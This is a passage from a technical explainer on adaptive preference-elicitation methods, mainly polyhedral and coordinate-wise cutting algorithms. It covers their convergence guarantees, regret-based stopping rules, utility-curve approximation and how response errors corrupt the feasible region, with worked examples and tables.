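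In the printer example, the smallest circle around the starting triangle has its centre at (1/2, 1/2) and a radius of about 0.71. If the first direction is horizontal, the cut is w₁ = 1/2 and the formula gives an attribute difference of (1/2, −1/2, −1/2). Doubling this difference does not move the cut, and gives the same pair as the original method's second query: a fast, expensive printer with ordinary print quality and a slow, cheap one with sharp print. The other cut in this round, w₂ = 1/2, compares a slow, expensive printer with sharp print to a fast, cheap one with ordinary print quality.

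A buyer with weights (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) would choose the slow printer and then the fast, cheap one. These two choices leave a square with sides of 1/2. The smallest circle around it has a radius of about 0.35, half what it was before.

A buyer with weights (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) would choose the fast printer first, which also halves the radius. Their second answer adds nothing, because someone who puts more than half of the weight on speed cannot also put more than half on resolution. Wei and colleagues accept that planning a round of cuts at once may reduce the region less per query.

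The next round raises another difficulty, because the pair of printers it needs may not exist. For the buyer who cares mostly about speed, the new circle is centred at (3/4, 1/4). The cut w₁ = 3/4 requires a difference proportional to (1, −3, −3), so one printer must lead on speed and trail by three times that amount on each of resolution and cheapness. Such a pair is possible if printers have graded scores, but not if each feature is simply present or absent. The method's guarantee depends on the researcher being able to show such pairs.

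The ball can also be slow to compute because, like the region's longest segment, it depends on the region's corners, and there can be too many of them to list.

### The guaranteed rate

Wei and colleagues prove that, with at least three attributes, each round multiplies the radius of the minimum enclosing ball by at most

√(1 − 1/(N − 1))

whatever the respondent's answers are. The diameter of the region is never more than twice this radius, so it must also shrink towards zero.

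Perpendicular cuts through the centre divide the ball into 2^(N−1) identical pieces, just as two such cuts divide a disc into quarters. The respondent's answers select one piece, which must contain the new region. The last step of the proof is to find the smallest ball that holds a piece.

Put the old centre at the origin, call the old radius r, and take the piece where every coordinate is non-negative. By symmetry, the centre of its smallest ball has the form (s, s, …, s). The hardest points to cover are the tips of the piece, such as (r, 0, …, 0). The squared distance from the new centre to a tip is

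(r − s)² + (N − 2)s² = r² − 2rs + (N − 1)s²

This is smallest at s = r/(N − 1), where it equals r²(1 − 1/(N − 1)). The origin is also a corner of the piece, but with three or more attributes it is no farther from the new centre than the tips are. Taking the square root gives the theorem.

With four attributes, each round multiplies the radius by at most √(2/3), or about 0.816. After 11 rounds the radius is at most 10.8 percent of its original length, and after 12 rounds at most 8.8 percent. A tenfold reduction is therefore guaranteed within 12 rounds, or 36 queries. The number rises quickly as attributes are added:

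| Attributes (N) | Radius multiplied each round by at most | Rounds for a tenfold reduction | Queries for a tenfold reduction | Perfect halvings to shrink the region tenfold in every direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.707 | 7 | 14 | 7 |
| 4 | 0.816 | 12 | 36 | 10 |
| 7 | 0.913 | 26 | 156 | 20 |
| 11 | 0.949 | 44 | 440 | 34 |
| 21 | 0.975 | 90 | 1,800 | 67 |

The guaranteed number of queries grows roughly with the square of the number of unknowns, while the number needed if every query cut the region exactly in half grows only linearly. A guarantee of 1,800 questions is too many for someone choosing a printer, so with many attributes the theorem is useful mainly as proof that the method eventually finishes.

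Most regions shrink faster than this. If the region is a cube and the cuts are parallel to its faces, each round halves the length of its sides. With four attributes, the diameter then falls more than tenfold in four rounds, or 12 queries.

Wei and colleagues believe theirs is the first such analysis of a polyhedral method that adapts its comparisons to earlier answers. Other kinds of algorithm already had guarantees. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, proved that a researcher who chooses the queries can recover the parameters efficiently. According to Zilberstein and colleagues, the number of queries their algorithm needs is close to the theoretical minimum. Ge and colleagues also showed that when the researcher does not control the comparisons, in many cases no amount of error-free data can determine the parameters,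 even though the researcher can learn to predict further answers.

Zilberstein and colleagues combine cutting with sieving. The computer starts with a long list of candidate weights that covers all the possibilities to within the desired accuracy. Each candidate also serves as a profile, because among profiles of equal length, the one a respondent likes best points in the same direction as their weights. The respondent compares profiles from a random sample until the computer can rank the whole sample. The computer then discards every candidate that the ranking shows cannot be the best. On average, each round discards at least half of the list. The expected number of queries for sieving has a limit that is known in advance, but sieving took more than 100 queries in simulations at high accuracy. Starting with up to 30 ordinary cuts and sieving only if necessary took fewer queries than either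 technique alone.

### The headset simulation

Wei and colleagues compared their method with the original one on 100 simulated buyers of wireless headsets. The headsets differed in four attributes, with average partworths of −0.7 for price, 0.7 for battery life, 0.4 for comfort and 0.6 for noise cancellation. The computer had no information about which partworths were positive. It started from a cube in which each of the first three partworths could be anything from −1 to 1. Each buyer answered up to 30 queries, in ten rounds of three.

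One test measured how many queries it took to settle the signs of the partworths. A company designing a headset needs to know at least the signs, since they show whether buyers want more or less of an attribute. With the coordinate-wise method, every point in the region had the correct signs after about 10 queries for all 100 buyers, while the centre of the ball had them after two.

The theory guarantees correct signs once the region is too small to reach from the true partworths to zero, so the guarantee depends on the partworth closest to zero. Wei and colleagues put the guaranteed number at 39 queries in this case, though their formula gives 51 for a buyer whose smallest partworth is 0.4. The method got the signs right after far fewer queries than either figure.

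The diameter also shrank more predictably under the coordinate-wise method. After each query it was the same for every buyer, which Wei and colleagues attribute mainly to the symmetrical starting cube. Under the original method, it varied noticeably from buyer to buyer between the 5th and 20th queries. The coordinate-wise method also did better on most other measures, though not at every query.

These conditions were favourable because the buyers were very similar to one another, with partworths that typically varied by only 0.05 around the average, and none was close to indifferent about any attribute. The test provides little evidence about buyers with a partworth near zero, because the sign of that partworth would take longer to determine.

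Wei and colleagues also used the regions to set prices. A seller has a new headset with better battery life and noise cancellation than a competitor's, but it is less comfortable. The seller wants to charge each buyer the highest price at which that buyer would still choose the new headset. It does not know the buyer's partworths, so it sets the highest price that works for every point in the feasible region. If the buyer's partworths were exactly average and the seller knew them, it could charge about 0.77, on a scale where the competitor charges 0.70. Without that knowledge it has to charge less, because the region still includes partworths at which the buyer would refuse 0.77.

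Under both methods, the gap between this cautious price and the ideal one shrank to almost nothing as more queries were asked. For the same number of queries, the gap was generally smaller under the coordinate-wise method and varied less between buyers.

### Stopping when the decision is settled

Each extra query is another chance for the respondent to quit. Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare possible outcomes of a heart transplant system, described by six measures such as survival on the waiting list. The 26 people who finished needed 39.8 queries on average, and as many as 74, to reach the target accuracy. Those who gave up quit after 8.3 queries on average. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues say in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) that surveys typically keep to around ten queries to avoid tiring people.

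A researcher who only needs to recommend one option can often stop long before the region is small. The regret of recommending option x to someone with weights w is the utility they lose by not getting their favourite:

regret(x, w) = (highest w·y among the available options y) − w·x

The maximum regret of x is its largest regret over the feasible region, which measures how bad recommending x could be. The minimax regret rule recommends the option whose maximum regret is smallest. With a fixed list of options, this is easy to compute by solving a linear program for each pair x and y to find the largest value of w·(y − x) in the region.

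In 2004, Boutilier, Sandholm and Shields applied this rule to learning preferences in auctions, and Boutilier and other colleagues developed it further in 2006. *RIGA* (2023) describes the usual stopping rule based on it, in which the researcher keeps asking until the smallest maximum regret falls below a chosen tolerance. If this regret reaches zero, the recommended option is certainly the best available.

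Suppose there are two attributes with weights w and 1 − w, and two options, X = (1, 0) and Y = (0.4, 0.8). X has a utility of w and Y a utility of 0.8 − 0.4w, so X is better when w is above about 0.571. If the answers so far show that w is between 0.5 and 0.75, either could be the better option:

| True w | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Regret of X | Regret of Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
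| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.56 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The maximum regret is 0.1 for X and 0.25 for Y, so the rule recommends X. A researcher who can tolerate a loss of 0.1 can stop here. Suppose the researcher can't, and one more answer shows that w is at least 0.6. X is now better than Y everywhere in the region, so its maximum regret is zero. The queries can stop, although w could still be anything from 0.6 to 0.75.

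With only two options, the researcher could ask which one the person prefers. The rule is more useful when the list is long or the options are too complicated to show.

Another cautious approach is to recommend the option with the best worst-case utility. Here the two options tie at first, because either could have a utility as low as 0.5. Regret distinguishes them because it compares each option with what the person could have had instead.

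A weakness of regret is that its size depends on how the researcher scales the utilities. Because the weights are made to sum to one, a loss of 0.1 at w = 0.5 counts the same under a tolerance of 0.1 as a loss of 0.1 at w = 0.75. A maximum regret of zero doesn't have this problem, since rescaling never changes which option is better.

The decision to be made can also guide the choice of queries. Halving the region may be wasteful if both halves lead to the same recommendation. Vayanos and colleagues choose queries to make the final recommendation as good as possible in the worst case, whatever the answers. They developed the approach with a Los Angeles agency in mind that has to allocate scarce housing to homeless people. In their simulations, it led to better worst-case recommendations than earlier methods. They also found that the best queries depend on whether the aim is to maximise worst-case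 utility or minimise worst-case regret. But choosing the queries is generally NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly.

The main risk of stopping early is that the options may change. Suppose someone adds a third option, Z = (0.9, 0.25), after the researcher has stopped with w between 0.6 and 0.75. Z is better than X if w is below about 0.714 and worse if w is above it, so the researcher has to start asking questions again. Zilberstein and colleagues chose to estimate the actual weights because the transplant policies that are feasible today may not be the ones available in a few years. They also point out that minimax regret, like cuts through the analytic centre, gives no advance limit on the number of queries.

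Reducing regret and locating the weights are the same goal if the researcher measures regret over every possible profile instead of a short list. Zilberstein and colleagues scale both the weights and the profiles to have length 1, and show that the maximum regret of an estimate is exactly half the square of its greatest possible distance from the true weights. To be sure of the weights to within 0.05, the researcher must reduce this maximum regret to 0.00125.

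## Can the method recover a curved utility function?

Many people would rather have 50 dollars for sure than a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing. A person whose utility is linear in money would be indifferent, because both options are worth 50 dollars on average.

Expected utility theory, which von Neumann and Morgenstern developed in the 1940s, allows for this by giving each amount of money x a utility u(x) that need not lie on a straight line. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the respondent prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. If the curve flattens as money increases, u(50) is more than halfway from u(0) to u(100), and the respondent takes the sure 50. As with linear utility, the researcher can choose the zero point and the scale, here by setting u(0) = 0 and u(100) = 1.

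### From a curve to increments

The polyhedral method finds a finite list of numbers, but a curve has infinitely many points, so Zhang et al. and Wei et al. both approximate the curve with straight segments that join at chosen amounts of money, called breakpoints. The unknown parameters are the increments in utility from each breakpoint to the next.

Breakpoints at 0, 50 and 100 give two increments, v₁ = u(50) − u(0) and v₂ = u(100) − u(50). They add up to 1, and neither is negative as long as the respondent never prefers less money. The method can therefore treat them like the weights in the printer example, with segments of the curve in place of attributes.

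An amount of money scores, on each segment, the fraction of that segment it covers. So 25 scores (0.5, 0), 50 scores (1, 0), 75 scores (1, 0.5) and 100 scores (1, 1). The utility of an amount is the sum of its scores multiplied by the increments. For a lottery, the researcher averages the scores of the outcomes. A lottery that pays 100 with probability p and otherwise nothing scores (p, p), so its expected utility is p × (v₁ + v₂) = p. If a respondent prefers 50 for sure to this lottery, then

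u(50) ≥ p

This is a linear inequality in the increments, so it cuts the feasible region like any other answer.

Suppose a respondent's true utility is u(x) = √(x/100), so u(50) is about 0.707. They choose the sure 50 when p is 0.5, the lottery when p is 0.75, and the sure 50 again when p is 0.625. After these three answers, the researcher knows that u(50) is between 0.625 and 0.75.

### A truthful answer can make a wrong cut

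Suppose instead that the researcher first offers this respondent a choice between 25 for sure and a 0.4 probability of 100. The true utility of 25 is 0.5, so the respondent takes the 25. The straight-line approximation gives 25 half the utility of 50, because 25 is halfway along the first segment. Under that approximation, the answer implies that u(50)/2 ≥ 0.4, or u(50) ≥ 0.8. This excludes the true value of 0.707, even though the respondent answered truthfully.

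The error comes from the gap between the true curve and the straight line from 0 to the curve's point at 50. At 25, the line has a height of 0.354 and the curve has a height of 0.5. Any lottery probability between these two heights would cause a wrong cut in this query.

Zhang and colleagues call this a direction error to distinguish it from a response error, but it damages the feasible region in the same way. The researcher now believes that u(50) is between 0.8 and 1, and might next offer a choice between 50 for sure and 100 with probability 0.9. The respondent truthfully picks the lottery, which lowers the upper limit to 0.9. Further queries of this kind bring the upper limit closer and closer to 0.8, and none of the answers contradicts an earlier one.

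Some direction errors do produce a contradiction. Wei and colleagues give an example with breakpoints at 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1 and a true utility of 1 − (x − 1)². The respondent chooses 0.3 for sure over a lottery that pays 0.1 with probability 0.45 and 0.5 with probability 0.55. The lottery pays 0.32 on average, so the respondent gives up 0.02 on average to avoid risk. But all three amounts lie on the same straight segment of the approximation, where a respondent who prefers more money would choose the option with the higher average. The answer fits the approximation only if the increment on that segment is negative, meaning that the respondent prefers less money.

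The researcher can detect the problem here without knowing the true curve, but only because the cut does not divide the feasible region. The polyhedral method's cuts are designed to pass through the region, so its direction errors cannot be detected this way.

### Adding breakpoints

The modified polyhedral method of Zhang and colleagues fixes this by turning every amount in a query into a breakpoint before making the cut. In the square-root example, 25 becomes a breakpoint and u(25) becomes a separate unknown. The answer now means only that u(25) ≥ 0.4, which is true. u(50) can be anything from 0.4 to 1, so its true value is still possible. The computer also rewrites the earlier inequalities in terms of the new increments. They remain correct because the amounts they involve are already breakpoints.

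This prevents direction errors but does nothing about response errors. It also adds unknowns. The region in this example was a line segment before the query and part of a triangle after it.

In each query, the respondent chooses between a sure amount of money and a lottery with two outcomes. As in the original method, the computer designs the two options for two imaginary respondents with the same budget. Money and probabilities can vary continuously, so both imaginary respondents can usually spend the whole budget, and Zhang and colleagues prove that the cut passes exactly through the analytic centre under mild conditions. They also replace the random budget with a search over ten budgets, keeping the one whose cut is closest to perpendicular to the longest axis.

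In the experiments, the new breakpoint was nearly always the sure amount. The ten budgets correspond to utilities of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 on the current estimate of the curve, so the candidate amounts are close together where the estimated curve is steep, and more breakpoints end up there. With a true utility of 1 − e^(−10x) for outcomes from −0.5 to 0.5, every new breakpoint from the fifth query onwards was at −0.04 or below, on the steep side of the curve.

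The researcher can limit the number of unknowns by rounding the amounts. With outcomes between −0.5 and 0.5, rounding to one decimal place allows at most 11 breakpoints. The region shrank much faster than with two or three decimal places, but the curve is coarser. Zhang and colleagues settled on two decimal places.

### How much 100 queries reveal

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated respondent with an S-shaped utility function, which is steepest around zero and flattens for large gains and losses. The respondent made no errors, and the first breakpoints were −0.5, 0, 0.25 and 0.5. Utility ran from 0 to 1.

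| Measure | 10 queries | 30 queries | 50 queries | 100 queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Largest error of the analytic-centre estimate at any breakpoint | 0.191 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.054 |
| Widest range of possible values for any increment | 1.000 | 0.516 | 0.417 | 0.154 |
| Widest range of possible utilities for any amount | 0.994 | 0.592 | 0.424 | 0.293 |

The estimate became fairly accurate long before there were enough answers to guarantee that accuracy. After 10 queries, about as many as a typical survey asks, the utility of at least one amount could still be almost anything from 0 to 1. After 100 queries, the widest range of possible utilities for an amount was still 0.293. The range for a single increment fell further, to 0.154, partly because extra breakpoints split the curve into smaller rises. The utility of an amount is the sum of several increments, so their uncertainties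 can add up.

The ranges stay wide because the method assumes little about the curve. Suppose a researcher knows that u(50) is exactly 0.707 and that more money is never worse. Then u(25) could still be anything from 0 to 0.707. If the researcher also knows that the curve never gets steeper as money increases, u(25) must be between 0.354 and about 0.561.

Zhang and colleagues compared their method with random relative utility splitting, which Armbruster and Delage described in 2015. The computer picks two outcomes at random for a lottery and offers the amount halfway between them for sure. It then sets the probability of the better outcome so that the answer halves the range of possible utilities for the sure amount, relative to the two lottery outcomes. With 50 queries, random splitting narrowed the range of possible curves well if the researcher knew either the curve's general shape or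 a limit on its steepness. The modified polyhedral method narrowed the range without either piece of information, but the test doesn't show which method is faster when both have the same prior knowledge.

Random splitting also produces more unknowns, because each query can introduce three new amounts. After 30 queries, its approximation of the curve has 93 dimensions.

In a second comparison, the researchers used the results of 30 queries to choose portfolios from ten financial indices, and tested them on later returns. Portfolios based on the polyhedral method performed similarly no matter how cautiously the investor treated the remaining uncertainty. Random splitting with only a steepness limit led to lower wealth at the most cautious setting. The ten indices included the VIX volatility index and Treasury yields, which investors cannot buy directly, so the results are weak evidence about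 real profits.

Bisection is a simpler way to narrow down the curve. The computer finds the breakpoint with the widest range of possible utilities and offers a choice between that amount for sure and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. If the probability of the best outcome equals the midpoint of the range, either answer halves the range. But bisection never adds breakpoints, so it can determine u(50) precisely and reveal almost nothing about u(25). Zhang and colleagues tried replacing some or all of the polyhedral queries with bisection, from one in every five to all five. More bisection generally gave tighter ranges at the existing breakpoints but fewer new breakpoints. They conjecture that their method eventually recovers the true curve, but have not proved how fast.

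They also sketch a version for products with several attributes, in which each attribute has its own utility curve and the product's utility is the sum across attributes. This removes part of the original linear assumption, since the tenth hour of battery life no longer has to be worth as much as the first. The value of one attribute still cannot depend on the level of another, although they suggest a possible extension for that case.

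### Using only existing breakpoints

Wei and colleagues avoid direction errors by asking only about amounts that are already breakpoints. The segments meet the true curve at every breakpoint, so comparing lotteries over those amounts gives the same answer with the approximation as with the true curve.

They combine this rule with their perpendicular cuts through the centre of the smallest enclosing ball. When every outcome is a breakpoint, a lottery's score on a segment is the probability of receiving at least the amount at the segment's upper end, so the designer can produce a planned cut by choosing the probabilities.

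Suppose the breakpoints are 0, 25, 50 and 100. The three increments start in the same triangle as the printer weights, and the first two cuts are again v₁ = 1/2 and v₂ = 1/2. The first cut compares 25 for sure with an even chance of 100 or nothing. For the second, the respondent can choose between

- 50 with probability 2/3, and otherwise nothing
- 100 with probability 1/3, and otherwise 25

Choosing the first lottery means (2/3) × u(50) is at least 1/3 + (2/3) × u(25), which simplifies to u(50) − u(25) ≥ 1/2. This is the planned cut, since v₂ is the rise in utility from 25 to 50.

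A choice between a sure amount and a two-outcome lottery cannot produce every possible cut. Zhang and colleagues ran a version of their method with fixed breakpoints and measured the angle between each cut's direction and the ideal one. In 21 of 50 queries, the angle was at most about 37 degrees, but in 7 it was more than 72 degrees. Wei and colleagues prove that lotteries with more outcomes can produce any cut.

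The resulting lotteries can be hard to judge, so a real respondent could easily choose the wrong one. In one example, the first query offers either a 75.1 percent chance of 0.5, or a 24.6 percent chance of 1.5 together with a 0.3 percent chance of 2.5.

In return, the guarantee for linear utility carries over to the curve. If N is now the number of segments, the upper bound on the difference between any two remaining curves shrinks by the same factor as before in each round of N − 1 queries. With fixed breakpoints, however, the method can only recover the straight-line approximation. Wei and colleagues show that the approximation differs from the true curve by at most

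L × h / 4

where L is the steepest slope the curve can have and h is the widest gap between neighbouring breakpoints. To see why, consider a segment on which utility rises by d. The curve is furthest above the segment if it climbs at slope L until it has risen by d and then stays flat. It reaches the top after a distance of d/L, where the segment has risen by only d × d/(L × h). The gap is d − d²/(L × h), which is largest when d is half of L × h, and then equals L × h / 4. If utility rises by at most 0.02 per dollar, breakpoints 50 dollars apart allow an error of up to 0.25, and breakpoints 10 dollars apart allow 0.05. (The square-root curve is infinitely steep at zero, so this bound does not cover it.)

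To recover the curve itself, Wei and colleagues alternate between cutting the region and adding a breakpoint halfway between two existing ones. The total error then comes partly from the remaining uncertainty about the increments and partly from the gap between the segments and the curve.

They also compared the coordinate-wise method with the polyhedral method on a utility function that really was made of three straight segments. The starting region was thin, with the first increment already known to within 0.02 and the second anywhere from 0 to almost 0.8. The polyhedral method's first four cuts were nearly parallel, and they narrowed the range of the second increment but not the first. The coordinate-wise method narrowed both steadily. After 12 queries there was no significant difference between the two methods. Wei and colleagues conclude that their coordinate-wise method is more stable,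 but nearly parallel cuts are a sensible start in a region this thin.

### When people distort probabilities

Both methods assume that respondents weigh outcomes by their actual probabilities, but psychologists and economists have found that people often don't. Cumulative prospect theory, which Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, describes a person's choices with two kinds of function. A value function V gives the value of gains and losses relative to a reference point, such as the person's current wealth. It is usually S-shaped, so each additional unit of gain or loss matters less as the total gain or loss grows. A distortion function g converts each probability into the weight the person gives it, with g(0) = 0 and g(1) = 1. It usually has an inverse S shape, meaning that people give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. Gains and losses have separate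 distortion functions.

Ignoring these distortions can cause another kind of wrong cut. Suppose a respondent values gains linearly, with V(50) = 0.5 and V(100) = 1, but treats a probability of 0.55 as if it were 0.45. They prefer a sure 50 to a 0.55 chance of 100, because 0.5 is more than 0.45. A researcher who assumes expected utility would conclude that u(50) ≥ 0.55 and that the respondent's utility is curved.

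*Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall* (Zhang, Delage and Xu, 2026) extends the polyhedral method to learn both a value function V and a probability weighting function g. It approximates each function with straight segments and uses the answers to cut the space of its increments. However, the value of a lottery multiplies two unknowns, so an answer can give an inequality that is not linear. For example, if V(100) is set to 1 and a respondent prefers 50 with probability 0.8 to 100 with probability 0.4, then g(0.8) × V(50) ≥ g(0.4). The boundary of such a cut is curved, so the remaining region may no longer be a polyhedron.

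The researcher can avoid the product by making sure one of its factors is already known. For example, if the 50 is certain, its weight is g(1) = 1 and the inequality becomes V(50) ≥ g(0.4), which is linear in the two unknowns. Zhang, Delage and Xu developed four types of query that keep the inequalities linear. They first learn the value function separately for gains and for losses, each together with its distortion function. They then use the distortion functions to design queries about the whole value function.

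Their application is a measure of financial risk, defined as the smallest amount of cash that would make a risky position acceptable to someone, such as a regulator, whose preferences follow the theory. They calculate this amount for the worst case because the answers leave many functions possible. They assume the usual S and inverse-S shapes, and their simulated respondents' preferences have those shapes too, so the tests don't show how the method would perform for someone whose preferences have a different shape.

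## What happens when one answer is wrong?

When a respondent picks the wrong profile, the resulting cut removes their true partworths from the feasible region. Sauré and Vielma write each update as the intersection of the current region with a half-space. An intersection can only remove points from the region, so no later answer can bring the true partworths back.

Even a small mistake can exclude the respondent's true utility parameters, because one false inequality is enough to do so. Suppose a respondent choosing among four cameras picks their second favourite. Two of the three resulting inequalities are true, because the respondent does prefer the chosen camera to two of the others. The third is false, because it ranks the chosen camera above the favourite.

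Abernethy, Evgeniou and colleagues (2008), in *Eliciting Consumer Preferences Using Robust Adaptive Choice Questionnaires*, call the resulting estimates inconsistent in the statistical sense: they do not approach the true values no matter how many more queries the respondent answers.

### An example with one unknown

Suppose there are two attributes with weights w and 1 − w, and the respondent's true w is 0.30. Each query offers a trade, in which the respondent gains 1 − t on the first attribute and loses t on the second. Accepting changes their utility by

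w(1 − t) − (1 − w)t = w − t

They should therefore accept if w is above t and decline if w is below it. The researcher chooses t, the point where the query cuts the range of possible weights.

At first w could be anything from 0 to 1, so the researcher sets t = 0.5. The respondent should decline, because the trade would lower their utility by 0.2, but they accept by mistake. They answer every later query correctly.

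| Query | Cut t | Correct answer | Answer given | Possible values of w afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | Decline | Accept | 0.5 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Decline | Decline | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.625 | Decline | Decline | 0.5 to 0.625 |
| 4 | 0.5625 | Decline | Decline | 0.5 to 0.5625 |

The researcher would now estimate w at 0.53, with an apparent error of at most about 0.03, and conclude that the two attributes matter about equally. In fact the second matters more than twice as much as the first, and the estimate is off by 0.23. Eight more correct answers would narrow the range to between 0.5 and 0.5002, but the estimate would still be off by 0.2.

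### Why no contradiction appears

The three later answers show that w is below 0.75, 0.625 and 0.5625. All three bounds are true and compatible with the false statement that w is above 0.5. Only a cut between 0.30 and 0.5 could reveal the conflict. At t = 0.4, for example, the respondent would decline, which would put w below 0.4 and contradict the statement that it is above 0.5.

The polyhedral method never uses this query, because Toubia and colleagues (2004) required every cut to cross the current region, and this region starts at 0.5. This rule avoids wasted queries, but it also excludes those that could expose a mistake. Since every cut leaves part of the region on each side, no choice can empty it.

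Twelve queries with two options each have 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences of answers. If each query halves the range of w, every sequence leaves a different interval, 1/4,096 wide. So every sequence matches the answers a perfectly accurate respondent would give for some value of w. Someone who answers every query by tossing a coin still receives an estimate that appears accurate to about 0.0001.

A fixed questionnaire would catch most coin-tossers. Suppose the researcher asks everyone the same 12 queries, with cuts at 1/13, 2/13 and so on up to 12/13. An accurate respondent accepts every trade up to some value of t and declines every trade above it, so only 13 of the 4,096 possible answer sequences are consistent. A coin-tosser has a 0.3 percent chance of producing one of them. A respondent with w = 0.30 who makes one mistake will contradict their other answers unless the mistake is at one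 of the two cuts nearest 0.30. Either of those mistakes would put the estimated range less than 0.07 from the true value.

Even 12 correct answers to the fixed questionnaire leave an interval 1/13 wide. The adaptive method is much more precise because it never asks a query whose answer is already implied by earlier ones. The fixed questionnaire does ask such queries, and they make it possible to detect mistakes, because a wrong answer can contradict the others.

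### Where the estimate ends up

Toubia and colleagues (2007) draw an example in which one wrong choice leaves the estimates on the wrong side of a cut, so they can get no closer to the true partworths than the border.

If the rest of the answers are correct and the region shrinks towards a single point, that point must lie on the border of the wrong cut. The point and the true partworths both satisfy all the correct inequalities, so the line segment between them does too. If the point lay strictly inside the wrong half-space, the part of the segment nearest the point would also satisfy the wrong inequality. That part would then belong to the region, so the region could not shrink to a point.

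With one unknown, the border is a single value, so the final error is the distance between the wrong cut and the truth. For the respondent with w = 0.30, it depends on which answer is wrong:

| Query answered wrongly | Cut t | Final error if all other answers are correct |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.075 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | 0.013 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | 0.019 |
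| 6 | 0.296875 | 0.003 |

Early mistakes usually cause the largest errors, because the region is still wide and the cut can be far from the true value. If all values of w are equally likely, a mistake on the first query leads to an average final error of 0.25. This average halves each time the mistake comes one query later, falling to about 0.0001 for a mistake on the twelfth query.

### The chance that the truth survives

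The simplest model of mistakes gives every answer the same probability p of being wrong, independently of the others. The truth is still in the region after n answers only if all n are correct, which has probability

(1 − p)ⁿ

If errors are independent and each answer has a 10 percent chance of being wrong (p = 0.1), the probability that all 12 answers are correct (n = 12) is 28 percent. That probability is 54 percent at an error rate of 5 percent, and 7 percent at an error rate of 20 percent.

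Researchers can estimate the error rate p by asking the same query twice. *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people repeat their choices between risky options about 75 to 85 percent of the time. Two answers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is (1 − p)² + p². An agreement of 85 percent corresponds to an error rate of about 8 percent, and 75 percent to about 15 percent. At these error rates, the probability that the polyhedron still contains the true parameters after 12 queries would be between 15 and 36 percent.

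People are less likely to repeat their answer when the options are nearly equal in value. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, each subject repeated a choice from the last steps of a procedure that had brought them close to indifference. They gave the same answer 70.8 percent of the time. According to the paper, reversal rates of up to a third are common. This matters because the polyhedral method also steers its later queries towards indifference.

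A constant error rate cannot capture this pattern. Toubia and colleagues (2007) assumed one mainly to keep their calculations manageable, and accepted that the real rate might depend on how close the profiles are in utility. The logit model includes this dependence. Under that model, a respondent with partworths of 6 and 14, which keeps w at 0.30, answers the first query wrongly 2 percent of the time, the cut at 0.25 wrongly 27 percent of the time and the cut at 0.375 wrongly 18 percent of the time. The error rate approaches 50 percent as the cuts get closer to 0.30.

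The truth is now far less likely to survive, but large errors are also less likely:

| Model of mistakes | Truth still in the region after 12 queries | Final estimate off by more than 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Constant error rate of 10 percent | 28 percent | 13 percent |
| Logit, partworths of 6 and 14 | 0.2 percent | 7 percent |

Under the logit model, most wrong answers occur when the cut passes close to the true partworths, so the cut excludes them by very little. The survival probability therefore exaggerates the harm, at least for a fairly accurate respondent. If the partworths are 3 and 7, the respondent gets the first query wrong 12 percent of the time, and the chance of a final error above 0.1 rises to 32 percent.

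Vayanos and colleagues go further than the logit model by allowing inconsistent answers only when the person's preference is marginal. If the respondent in the example made mistakes only on trades that change their utility by less than 0.05, every wrong cut would be within 0.05 of the true value. With one unknown, the final error would also be at most 0.05 once the region was very narrow.

With two or more unknowns, a later correct answer can make the error from an earlier mistake larger. Let a and b be the differences between two partworths and their true values, so that the truth is at a = 0 and b = 0. A mistaken answer gives a ≥ 0.01, which misses the truth by only 0.01. A later, correct answer gives a + 0.1b ≤ 0.005. Together, the two inequalities require b ≤ −0.05, so the whole region is now at least 0.05 from the truth. The second cut is nearly parallel to the first and has removed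 the part of the region closest to the truth. The original polyhedral method doesn't rule out nearly parallel cuts.

### What happens to the guarantees

The rate of shrinkage that Wei and colleagues guarantee for their coordinate-wise method holds even if the respondent makes mistakes, because the proof covers every possible sequence of answers. But after a mistake, the region may no longer contain the true partworths, and the method can then converge on the wrong ones at the guaranteed rate.

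After a wrong answer, the diameter also no longer limits the estimate's error. In the example, the diameter falls to 0.0625 after four answers, but the actual error is 0.23. A researcher who stops once the diameter is small enough would therefore stop without noticing the error.

Regret bounds fail in a similar way. In *RIGA*, the maximum regret covers only the parameter values that satisfy all past answers. Suppose the respondent must choose between option P = (1, 0), with utility w, and option Q = (0, 0.7), with utility 0.7(1 − w). P is better if w is above about 0.41. After the mistaken first answer, every value in the region is at least 0.5, so the maximum regret of P is zero, the questioning stops, and the researcher recommends P as certainly optimal. For this respondent, P has a utility of 0.3 and Q has a utility of 0.49, so the recommended option is worse by 0.19.

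The stopping rule made the mistake worse here by ending the questionnaire before the respondent could give more information. More queries could have helped a method that can revise earlier answers, but they would not have helped the polyhedral method.

A wrong answer also makes cautious decisions unreliable. After the first answer, the worst-case utility of P appears to be 0.5, but its real utility is 0.3. Wei and colleagues' cautious headset prices have the same weakness, because a buyer whose partworths are outside the region may refuse to pay them.

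### Slips, misreadings and changing preferences

The calculations above treat mistakes as isolated accidents. Chen and Liu list several causes of response error, including limited attention, mood and imperfect perception of the query, and distinguish these from utility that itself varies with the circumstances. Separating slips, misreadings and changes in preference is useful for the polyhedral method because they produce different patterns in the answers.

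A slip affects one answer. The respondent clicks the wrong button or overlooks a price, and would probably answer correctly if asked again. A recording error has the same effect. The survival formula fits slips best because one slip does not make the next more likely.

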